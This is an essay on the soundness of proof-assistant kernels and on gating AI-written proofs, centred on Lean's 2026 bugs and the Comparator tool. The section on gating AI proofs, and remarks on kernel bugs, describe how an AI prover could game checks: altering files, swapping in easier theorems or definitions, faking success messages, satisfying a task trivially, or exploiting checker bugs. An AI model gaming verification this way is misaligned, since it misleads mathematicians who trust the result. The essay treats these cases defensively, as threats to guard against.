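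In July 2026 a bug in this code became widely known. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive integer and repeatedly halve the number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's official kernel and a recent version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

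Leonardo de Moura then wrote a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel did not check certain arguments in nested inductive types. Lean's ordinary commands do check these arguments, so only a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel could reach the bug. De Moura describes it as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's theory.

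Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it lacked an unrelated check on the names of types. Jeremy Chen had reported that gap, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof passed the older version because it combined the two errors. The old nanoda accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

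More bugs followed, and AI helped to find several. Patrick Hulin had already discovered one with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (July 2026). The notes for version 4.33.0 (August 2026) list twelve changes to the kernel and related code, including the fixes for Hulin's bug and Kumar's. Five of the changes corrected soundness bugs, and a sixth corrected a possible one. The rest made the code stricter without fixing any known soundness bug. Two of the five bugs affected comparator, a tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, while the other three required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel or otherwise posed no threat to comparator.

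Lean 4.33.1 fixed two more soundness bugs in the kernel on August 21. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one of them with the company's internal models and reported it. The bug came from a cache of earlier comparisons. If the kernel had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal without comparing them. This inference is logically valid, but Lean's comparison procedure sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so the result of a comparison could depend on which comparisons the kernel had made earlier. This could leave a recursion rule that did not match its own type. The cache now stores only pairs that the kernel has compared directly.

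### Seven bugs in a month, or 56 in twenty years

Lean's developers fixed at least seven soundness bugs between July 22 and August 21, 2026. Rocq's list had 56 entries after twenty years, fewer than three a year. Lean's rate was about thirty times higher, mostly because people were looking harder for bugs. OpenAI's models and several independent researchers were searching Lean's kernel that summer, while most of Rocq's bugs were found before AI models could do this kind of work.

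The lists also use different criteria. Rocq's includes errors in a reporting command and in its separate checker, while Lean's release notes classify bugs partly by whether they affect comparator. Rocq's list is far longer than Lean's record from the summer, although a commenter on Hacker News claimed that Lean has had the most soundness bugs of any proof assistant. HOL Light's record may be short because its kernel is simple, or because fewer people have a reason to attack it.

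Giving the same AI models the same budget to search each kernel for bugs would be more informative. Even then, the number of bugs found would not show how often false theorems have entered a library. Rocq's developers estimate the risk of each bug and consider several unlikely to occur by chance. Mathlib's contributors have no reason to write a proof that depends on a strange nested type, but an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might have one.

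### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Paulson drew a broader lesson from the Collatz affair in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He complained that Lean and Rocq put so many features into the part of the system that has to be correct. He did not claim that Isabelle is safe: "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow."

Unlike Lean, HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL construct inductive types outside the kernel. When a user defines a type of trees, for example, a program builds it from existing types and proves, step by step, that it has the expected constructors and allows recursion. If the program omits a check, one of the kernel's steps fails and the user gets an error message, whereas the same omission in Lean's kernel produced a false theorem.

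Proof objects alone don't seem to explain why Lean and Rocq build inductive types into their kernels. Paulson writes, in a sentence discussed by commenters on Hacker News, that only systems with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel. But Metamath also has proof objects, and set.mm constructs recursion from the axioms of set theory. Isabelle can record proof terms without moving its inductive types into the kernel.

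The more important reason is probably conversion. A kernel that evaluates recursive functions has to implement the rules for recursion and ensure that they are safe. One commenter notes that HOL Light's kernel evaluates almost nothing beyond applying a function to its argument. All other evaluation happens outside the kernel, through explicit equations. This keeps the kernel small, but it is also why HOL Light needs so many steps per theorem. Lean's developers could follow Paulson's advice only by having proofs spell out many steps that the kernel now computes, or by finding another way to keep proofs short.

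A partial move is possible. Lean 3 translated nested types into simple inductive types outside the kernel, so the kernel needed rules only for the simple ones. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel to make it faster. According to Carneiro, the current procedure still does much of the old translation internally. Moving it back out would make some definitions slower, but the kernel would no longer contain the code where Kumar's bug occurred.

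Lean's developers have so far emphasized testing and additional checkers more. After the Collatz bug, they promised in the release notes for version 4.32.2 (July 2026) to invest in both, and in stricter checks within the kernel. Version 4.33.1 added one such check. The kernel used to install the recursion rules it generated without checking them again. Now it verifies that each rule has the right type, so an error in generating a rule is less likely to produce a false theorem. The new Arena tests serve a similar purpose, since a bug found in one checker becomes a test for all the others.

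Independent checkers need proof objects. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that the main drawback of proof objects is the memory they take up. Robin Milner's computer could address little more than 1 MB in 1972. Fifty years later, Paulson's had 32 GB, but proofs had grown too.

A simple kernel protects better against mistakes than against deliberate attacks. An LCF system normally runs the proof script in the same process as the kernel, so a hostile script may attack the protection around the kernel instead of looking for an error in its ten rules. A checker on another computer can verify a proof object without running any code from the proof's author. It processes only data, though that data may still exploit a bug in the checker.

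### What a Metamath verifier leaves unchecked

Metamath's verifiers are so short partly because they leave two tasks to other programs. One is checking definitions, which basic verifiers treat as axioms. If a database defined c as 0 and later defined c as 1, the verifier would accept both, along with a proof of 0 = 1.

A safe definition must introduce a new symbol, avoid using that symbol to define itself, and treat its variables correctly. Mmj2 can check these conditions for set.mm. A few basic definitions, including the one for "if and only if", don't have the standard form, so people have to justify them separately. Anyone who accepts a new Metamath file from an unknown author needs to either run the definition check or forbid new axioms and definitions.

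The other task is to make sure that every formula has only one reading. Metamath compares strings of symbols and does not know how a person would group them. Set.mm puts brackets around every implication for this reason. Suppose a database left them out, and let ⊥ stand for a false statement:

1. ⊥ → ⊥ is true, since every statement implies itself.
2. ⊥ → ⊥ → ⊥ is also provable, as ⊥ → (⊥ → ⊥), an instance of the axiom ax-1.
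3. The string in step 2 can also mean (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥. With this reading, ax-mp combines it with step 1 and gives ⊥.

A verifier that compares only symbols accepts each step, because both readings have the same string. Kernels that store formulas as trees distinguish the two readings. Metamath Zero does too, and its verifier also checks definitions. It still checks set.mm in a fraction of a second, so Metamath's speed advantage doesn't depend on omitting these checks.

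### What a second checker adds

In a June 2026 presentation, Lean (2026) named several independent kernels and argued that disagreement between them reveals bugs that no single kernel would catch alone. The bugs of the following two months tested this claim.

| Error in the official kernel or its software | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | lacked the error, but an older version accepted Kumar's proof because of another one | had the same error |
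| Wrong test for whether a type is a proposition | had the same error | probably unaffected |
| Comparisons that depend on earlier ones | rejected both known false proofs | – |
| Overflow in Lean's runtime system | unaffected | probably affected, since it uses the same runtime system |

Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had translated that part of the official kernel into Lean. Following the kernel closely is useful for studying it, but two programs with the same algorithm can easily share an error. Nanoda is more independent, but it also accepted a false proof that depended on the wrong test for propositions.

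A second checker protects less against deliberate attacks than against honest mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated and the faulty proofs are honest mistakes, both will accept about one in a million. But an attacker can write one file that exploits a bug in each checker. De Moura still regards the Collatz case as evidence for independent checking, because the proof needed two different bugs and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. This protection depends on users keeping every checker up to date.

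With fast checkers, the extra protection takes little additional time. Based on the November 2026 results, also running nano-lean on Mathlib would add about 3% to the official kernel's time. At the speeds Bartlett measured in October 2025, a computer could check set.mm with all six Metamath verifiers, one after another, in 33 seconds. HOL Light and Isabelle would gain less at present because they would first have to record their proofs.

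### Checkers with correctness proofs

A second checker makes errors less likely, but a mathematical proof that a checker accepts only what its specification allows can rule out some of them completely. Such a proof does not show that the logic itself is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Rocq cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof of Rocq's soundness written in Rocq needs some extra assumption.

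| Checker | What the proof covers | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Candle, for HOL Light | the whole system, down to its machine code | the hardware, the operating system, and the proof assistant HOL4, which checked the proof |
| Roßkopf and Nipkow's checker, for Isabelle | the logic Pure and a checker for its proof terms | the ML compiler, and the translation of the checker into ML |
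| MetaRocq, for Rocq | a type checker that accepts exactly the well-typed expressions of its version of the logic | that evaluation terminates, and the test for recursive functions; some features of Rocq |
| Lean4Lean, for Lean | the main functions that infer types, evaluate and compare | inductive types, access to the components of structures, adding new definitions; some unproved conjectures |

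Candle has the most extensive correctness proof of these checkers. Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues rebuilt HOL Light in CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler, and proved that every theorem the running program produces is valid in higher-order logic. The proof therefore covers the compiler and runtime system, which caused problems for Lean and aren't counted in HOL Light's 500 lines. HOL Light's small kernel helped make the proof feasible, though the verified compiler took years of separate work.

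Roßkopf and Nipkow wrote their checker for Isabelle in Isabelle itself. They call it inefficient, and it needs complete proof terms, which few Isabelle users record.

MetaRocq's checker cannot yet process Rocq's standard library because it lacks eta-conversion (the rule that f equals the function taking x to f(x)) and a feature of Rocq's universes. Its speed therefore cannot be compared fairly with rocqchk's. The checker also assumes that the test for terminating recursion is correct, but that test contained the error fixed after Rocq 9.2.0. Still, the project's developers found a bug in Rocq while proving that unused variables can be removed from a typing argument.

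Carneiro took the opposite approach with Lean4Lean, first writing a checker that could handle all of Mathlib and then beginning to verify it. On one thread of an Intel i7-1255U, the checker took 58.8 minutes for Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, compared with 44.5 minutes for the official kernel. It was 21% and 40% slower on two smaller libraries. The correctness proof does not slow the checker down, but the need to verify a program may discourage complicated optimisations.

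Lean4Lean's proof is unfinished for the code where the Collatz bug occurred, so the verification would not have caught that bug. It did find a different bug. Every Lean expression carries a 20-bit field that the kernel uses to check whether the expression contains certain variables. For an extremely deep expression, the field overflowed, and Lean's error handling continued with the value zero, which means no such variables. Carneiro noticed this because the theorem about the field could not be proved. Lean's developers changed the code so that the program stops instead, but Lean4Lean's proof still relies on an assumption about the field that is, strictly speaking, false.

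Carneiro's 2019 thesis claimed to prove on paper that a Lean expression has only one type, up to conversion. While formalizing the argument, Carneiro found an error in it. The statement is now a conjecture, and part of Lean4Lean's verification depends on it. The thesis's proof that Lean is consistent, relative to a strong form of set theory, can avoid this conjecture.

Isabelle still lacks a practical independent checker for everything its users prove. Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer, wrote on the mailing list that such a checker would need a common definition of higher-order logic for all systems in the HOL family, a different programming language with a reliable compiler, and separate people to write and maintain it. Wenzel suggested CakeML as the language and an export from Isabelle to OpenTheory as a first step, but expected that Isabelle would have to change for the export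 to work.

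## What it costs to gate proofs written by AI

An AI's proof usually arrives as a script. Lean runs the code in a script while elaborating it, and that code could delete files, replace the theorem with an easier one, or print a false success message. A gate therefore has to run the script in isolation, compare its theorem with a trusted copy, and run a checker.

### From a script to a verdict

Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs, takes two files. The trusted file states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the AI's file repeats the statement and adds a proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then goes through these steps:

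1. It compiles the trusted file in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can read files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build folder.
2. It exports the compiled file to text in a second sandbox, which doesn't allow writing to the build folder either.
3. It compiles and exports the AI's file in the same way.
4. It compares the two statements, including every definition they use.
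5. It rejects the proof if it depends on an axiom that the user hasn't permitted.
6. It runs Lean's kernel on the exported proof. Users can add nanoda as a second checker.

Comparing the definitions stops an AI from making a theorem easier to prove by changing what its terms mean. Suppose the task is to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and the AI's file defines "prime" to mean "odd". The theorem looks the same but has an easy proof. Comparator rejects the file because its definition of "prime" differs from the one in the task.

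Exporting to text is also a precaution against doctored files. Lean maps compiled files directly into memory and follows the pointers inside them, so opening a doctored one could compromise the program that reads it.

Comparator's verdict is reliable only if the user trusts everything the trusted file imports and has not already compiled the AI's file outside the sandbox, because its code might have changed the trusted file. The sandbox must also have no hole that the script can exploit. The kernel that checks the proof must be correct, or at least one of the two if nanoda checks it as well.

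Earlier gates worked similarly. SafeVerify, which Rute (2025) described in *FRO's new verifier*, compared statements, replayed the proofs and checked the axioms. Lean FRO developed Comparator to judge entries in AIMO, a series of mathematics competitions for AI. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (December 2025), Rute still considered it a beta version at best, but urged people to use it for theorems that an AI claims to have proved. Lean's standard installation now includes it.

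The largest public use of Comparator is probably lean-eval, a benchmark of hard theorems for AI systems to prove in Lean. Most of the theorems have a known proof on paper. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* explains that people review each new problem, while Comparator alone determines whether a solution is accepted. Nobody judges whether the proof is readable or reusable. A submitter specifies one problem, the AI system and the exact version of the code, so the code can't change after submission. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda must accept the proof, according to Lean's instructions for the benchmark.

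ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the lean-eval leaderboard with 45 solved problems. By November 2026, Axiom Prover led with 264, including the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture and John Milnor's theorem that a seven-dimensional sphere can have an unusual smooth structure. The benchmark grew between the two rankings, so the counts are out of different totals. The ranking also puts the Aristotle system at a disadvantage, because the organisers usually dropped problems that it could solve in a single query.

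### The cost as a sum

Suppose an AI makes n attempts at one theorem, and m of them compile. The gate's total cost is then

L + R + nE + m(X + K₁ + … + Kₖ)

Here L is the one-time cost of preparing the library, and R is the cost of reviewing the formal statement. Each attempt costs E to elaborate. An attempt that compiles also costs X to export and K₁, …, Kₖ to check with each of the k checkers.

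A script with a wrong step normally fails to compile, so the gate spends only E on it. Elaboration speed therefore matters more than kernel speed for rejecting ordinary mistakes in Lean. The checkers matter for attempts that compile, which include nearly all the correct ones and any that exploit a bug.

Lean-eval keeps L low by downloading compiled libraries. If a file is missing, the process stops instead of rebuilding the library. A more cautious gate could also check Mathlib once with both required checkers. This would take about 50 minutes of virtual CPU time at the speeds in the November 2026 round of the Lean kernel arena.

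Much of this one-time work can end up being repeated for every proof, because each export file includes the parts of Mathlib that the theorem depends on, and the checkers check them again with each submission. In the extreme case, a thousand proofs that each depend on all of Mathlib would take the two checkers about 830 hours, or 17.5 hours with nano-lean alone. A checker that kept Mathlib in memory after checking it once would only have to check the new material. Smetamath already works this way for Metamath, and nothing in Lean's logic prevents a Lean checker from doing the same.

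### The Navier–Stokes proof and 2 + 2 = 4

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

An unreleased OpenAI model found the proof. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time and finished 88 hours after the effort began. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. The Next Web reports that OpenAI put the cost of finding the proof in the millions of dollars.

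The Lean code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* proves two of the four statements in the official description of the prize problem, one for all of space and one for a periodic flow. It also proves that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down without any outside force. The repository includes files for Comparator, so others can run the gate themselves. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

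This material is now a test in the Lean Kernel Arena, with a 1.5 GB export file. In Breitner's late November results, the official kernel took 11.2 minutes and nano-lean, the fastest checker, took about 16 seconds. The official kernel used 2.5 GB of memory, according to the arena's *Checker "official"*.

The time to elaborate the scripts has to be estimated from Mathlib. Building Mathlib takes about 15 times as many instructions as re-checking it. At that ratio, elaborating everything in the Navier–Stokes file would take about 2.8 processor-hours. The actual time is probably lower, because the build downloads Mathlib's compiled files and elaborates only OpenAI's own scripts.

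For comparison, lean-eval's starter exercise is called two_plus_two. A proof of 2 + 2 = 4 for natural numbers needs little beyond the first file of Lean's basic definitions, which the arena uses as a test. The table gives the checking times for that whole file, so they overstate the time needed for such a short proof.

| Cost | 2 + 2 = 4 | Navier–Stokes and Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | at least 1.5 s if the file imports Mathlib | up to about 2.8 h (estimate) |
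| Size of the export | about 3.6 MB | 1.5 GB |
| Official kernel | 0.38 s | 11.2 min |
| nanoda | 0.15 s | 8.2 min |
| nano-lean, as an alternative | 0.03 s | 16 s |
| Statement to review | one line | definitions of the equations, smoothness, forces and energy |

Apart from the review, loading Mathlib is the largest cost for 2 + 2 = 4, and it can be much larger than the table shows. *Lean's I/O usage while using Mathlib* (Kantorov, 2025) reported that importing Mathlib from a networked disk took 40 seconds, and up to 20 minutes when 128 processes ran at once. Divided among the 128 processes, 20 minutes is about nine seconds each. Anyone who trains an AI on millions of short proofs would want to load the library once and reuse it.

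For the Navier–Stokes proof, elaboration probably takes longer than checking. Checking with both of lean-eval's required checkers takes 19.4 minutes, about a tenth of the total time if the estimate for elaboration is right. Switching to the two fastest checkers, nano-lean and gruszka, would reduce the checking time to 38 seconds but would not change the elaboration time.

Checking the proof costs very little compared with finding it. At a dollar per processor-hour, running both required checkers would cost about 32 cents. A faster checker would make no practical difference to a project like this one, though it could matter to a service that checks thousands of submissions a day.

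### When checkers disagree

Adding checkers to a gate makes it less likely to accept a false proof but more likely to reject a correct one. Of the 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, 27 accepted the Navier–Stokes file, six declined to judge it and two ran out of time. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected it after 76 seconds, along with six of the other 149 valid files.

A gate that required every checker to accept a proof would therefore have rejected a correct solution to a Millennium Prize problem. It seems better to require two or three checkers with good records and have a person investigate any disagreement. That investigation may cost more than all the computer time.

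Every gate also needs a time limit, because the 65-kilobyte file that keeps Lean's official kernel running for 14.5 seconds would keep it running for four hours if submitted a thousand times. Lean-eval also limits each submitter to four active submissions.

### Gates for the other systems

Metamath leaves almost all the work to whoever produces the proof. Its files contain no scripts, so a gate doesn't run any code from the AI, and E and X are zero. The gate has to compare the theorem, axioms and definitions with a trusted copy, and it needs a memory limit. In October 2025, metamath-knife took about 13 microseconds per proof on set.mm. Rechecking all of set.mm for each submission would take only about half a second.

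Running a HOL Light script in a sandbox protects the computer, but the script could still use OCaml's loopholes to create a theorem without proving it. A safer gate would record the kernel's steps and replay them in a clean process, as the Flyspeck team did for the main text of the Kepler proof. If the AI's operator supplied the recording, the gate would not need to run the script. But these recordings are very large.

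Isabelle has the same problem. Its proof terms could serve as the recording, but a gate would first need a practical checker for them.

A Rocq gate would work much like Lean's. It would compile the script in a sandbox and run rocqchk on the result. The checking time is harder to predict because rocqchk doesn't use Rocq's virtual machine. Lean's kernel can also take a long time to check a short proof, but a Lean gate can then try another checker.

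A Lean gate can avoid elaboration too, by taking the export file instead of the script. The AI's operator would then run the script, as in Metamath, and the gate would only compare the statement and run the checkers. For the Navier–Stokes proof, this would replace hours of elaboration with a 1.5 GB upload and, with nano-lean, 16 seconds of checking. But scripts are much smaller, which is probably one reason lean-eval takes them, and people can learn more from a script than from the export file's list of numbered expressions.

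### Why AI systems mostly write Lean

If fast checking had been the main concern, AI developers would probably have chosen Metamath, and some did at first. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained GPT-f, an early language model for proofs, on set.mm, and the library's maintainers accepted several of the shorter proofs it found. Metamath suited this work because programs can read and verify its files very easily.

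*Automated Theorem Proving for Metamath* (Carneiro, Brown and Urban, 2023) presented the first **hammer** for Metamath, a tool that passes a goal to general-purpose automatic provers and translates any proof they find back into Metamath. The provers were tested on set.mm, which then had 40,338 theorems. They solved 68% of the problems when they were given the earlier theorems used in the human proof. Supplying those theorems made the task much easier, because choosing them from the whole library is a large part of finding a proof.

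Since then, most of the well-known results have been in Lean. De Moura's *The State of Lean* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and several start-ups that build AI provers among Lean's users. It also notes that systems from Harmonic and ByteDance reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In another talk, de Moura describes how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon used ChatGPT to write a Lean proof for a problem on which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000. By September 2026 a complete AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, by Anthropic, "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

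AI also proves that software is correct. According to a Lean presentation from June 2026, a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The presentation also covers Ilya Sergey's verification of part of Move, a language for blockchain contracts. With help from Claude, Sergey wrote 39,000 lines in 27 working days, which he estimated would have taken five or six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

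A commenter on the Computational Complexity post pointed to three Isabelle entries on Turing machines in the Archive of Formal Proofs that relied on language models. Their formal proofs are around a thousand times as long as the proofs on paper. Another commenter, discussing a Lean library, thought that heavy use of AI affects code length more than the subject does. If AI-written proofs are generally this long, elaboration and checking will take longer than the figures for human-written libraries suggest.

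Rocq and HOL Light have had hammers for years, as Carneiro and colleagues note, but no AI-written proof in either system seems to be as well known as the ones in Lean.

Lean's library, Mathlib, is one reason for its lead. An AI can cite a theorem from Mathlib instead of proving it again, and most lean-eval problems can be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions. Automation such as `simp` and the newer `grind` also helps. According to Lean's June presentation, better automation makes proofs more compact, and compact proofs are better training data. This is plausible, but the presentation includes no experiment that tests it.

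Lean's popularity also reinforces itself, because companies that train models on Lean publish more Lean proofs. Lean's lead among AI provers therefore isn't strong evidence that its logic suits AI best. A fair test would require training the same model on equally large libraries in several systems, and no such libraries exist.

The difficulty of writing formal proofs may matter less from now on. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that producing them was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. An AI can do the tedious work, but its operator still pays for every token, so an AI working in Metamath would do better to write a program that fills in the routine steps than to write them all out itself.

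### Writing in Lean and checking something simpler

An AI could write its proof in Lean, and a translator could turn it into a format like Metamath Zero's. The gate could then use a very small checker, and the file's size would be a good guide to the checking time. The translator wouldn't have to be trustworthy, since an error in translating the proof would only make the checker reject it. The gate would still have to check that the translated statement means the same as the original.

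The main obstacle is conversion, because the translated proof would have to spell out the steps that Lean's kernel computes. How much this would enlarge a typical proof is unknown. As a rough guide, translating Metamath Zero proofs to OpenTheory makes them about thirty times as large. The same growth would turn the Navier–Stokes export into 45 GB. Nano-lean reads and checks the present file in 16 seconds, or about 91 MB per second. At that speed, a simple checker would need more than eight minutes for the translation.

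A simpler format would therefore probably not make this gate faster, but the program to trust would be smaller and checking times would be more predictable. A smaller change would be to add hints to Lean's export that record which definitions to unfold, much as Courant and Leroy suggest for Rocq. These hints would probably enlarge the file much less than a full translation would.

Carneiro and colleagues faced a related trade-off with their hammer. When their translation gave the automatic provers more information about what Metamath's symbols mean, the provers generally solved more problems but also used kinds of reasoning that the hammer couldn't turn back into Metamath proofs. An AI that uses everything Lean offers would make its proofs harder to translate in the same way.

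### What the statement means

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The Navier–Stokes problem requires the outside force to be smooth. If the formal statement had left out this condition, an AI could have proved that the fluid reaches infinite speed by choosing an infinite force. All 36 checkers could then have accepted the proof, even though it didn't solve the problem.

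Small details of notation can matter as much. One problem in lean-eval concerns log(1 + 1/m) for integers m. Lean displays an arrow in front of m to show that it converts m to a real number before dividing. Integer division in Lean drops the remainder, so without the conversion 1/5 would be 0, and the logarithm would be 0 for every m above 1. A reviewer has to know this and look for the arrow.

In *Kimina Prover Preview*, a discussion that Baksys (2025) started, Jason Rute remarked that many problems in MiniF2F, a widely used benchmark of competition problems, were wrong. He suggested running an AI prover on the negation of every problem. If it can prove the negation, the original statement is false and needs correcting. This method finds false statements, but not ones that are true and too easy.

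Some tasks also ask the AI to supply a definition, which makes cheating easier. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the AI has to fill in a proposition P and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to P. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the AI can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence by reflexivity. Comparator accepts this, so according to Lean's documentation, such solutions always need an additional verifier, possibly a person.

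Review is still far less work than reading the whole proof. For the Navier–Stokes result, a reviewer has to read the final theorems and the definitions they depend on, but can ignore the thousands of intermediate steps. One review covers any number of attempts at the same theorem. But when an AI chooses its own theorems, each one needs its own review, and R can easily become the largest term in the sum.

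The review can also be made more reliable if two people write the statement independently and ask an AI to prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. They could also test a new definition on familiar examples. For a definition of prime numbers, they could prove that 7 is prime and 9 is not. These proofs take little computing time to check. However, both people may still misunderstand the original problem in the same way.

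If Mathlib's contributors changed a definition, the meaning of a carefully reviewed theorem statement could change even though its text stayed the same. Lean-eval compiles each problem with several versions of Lean and Mathlib, but it doesn't compare what the statement means in each, so someone would have to review the statement again.
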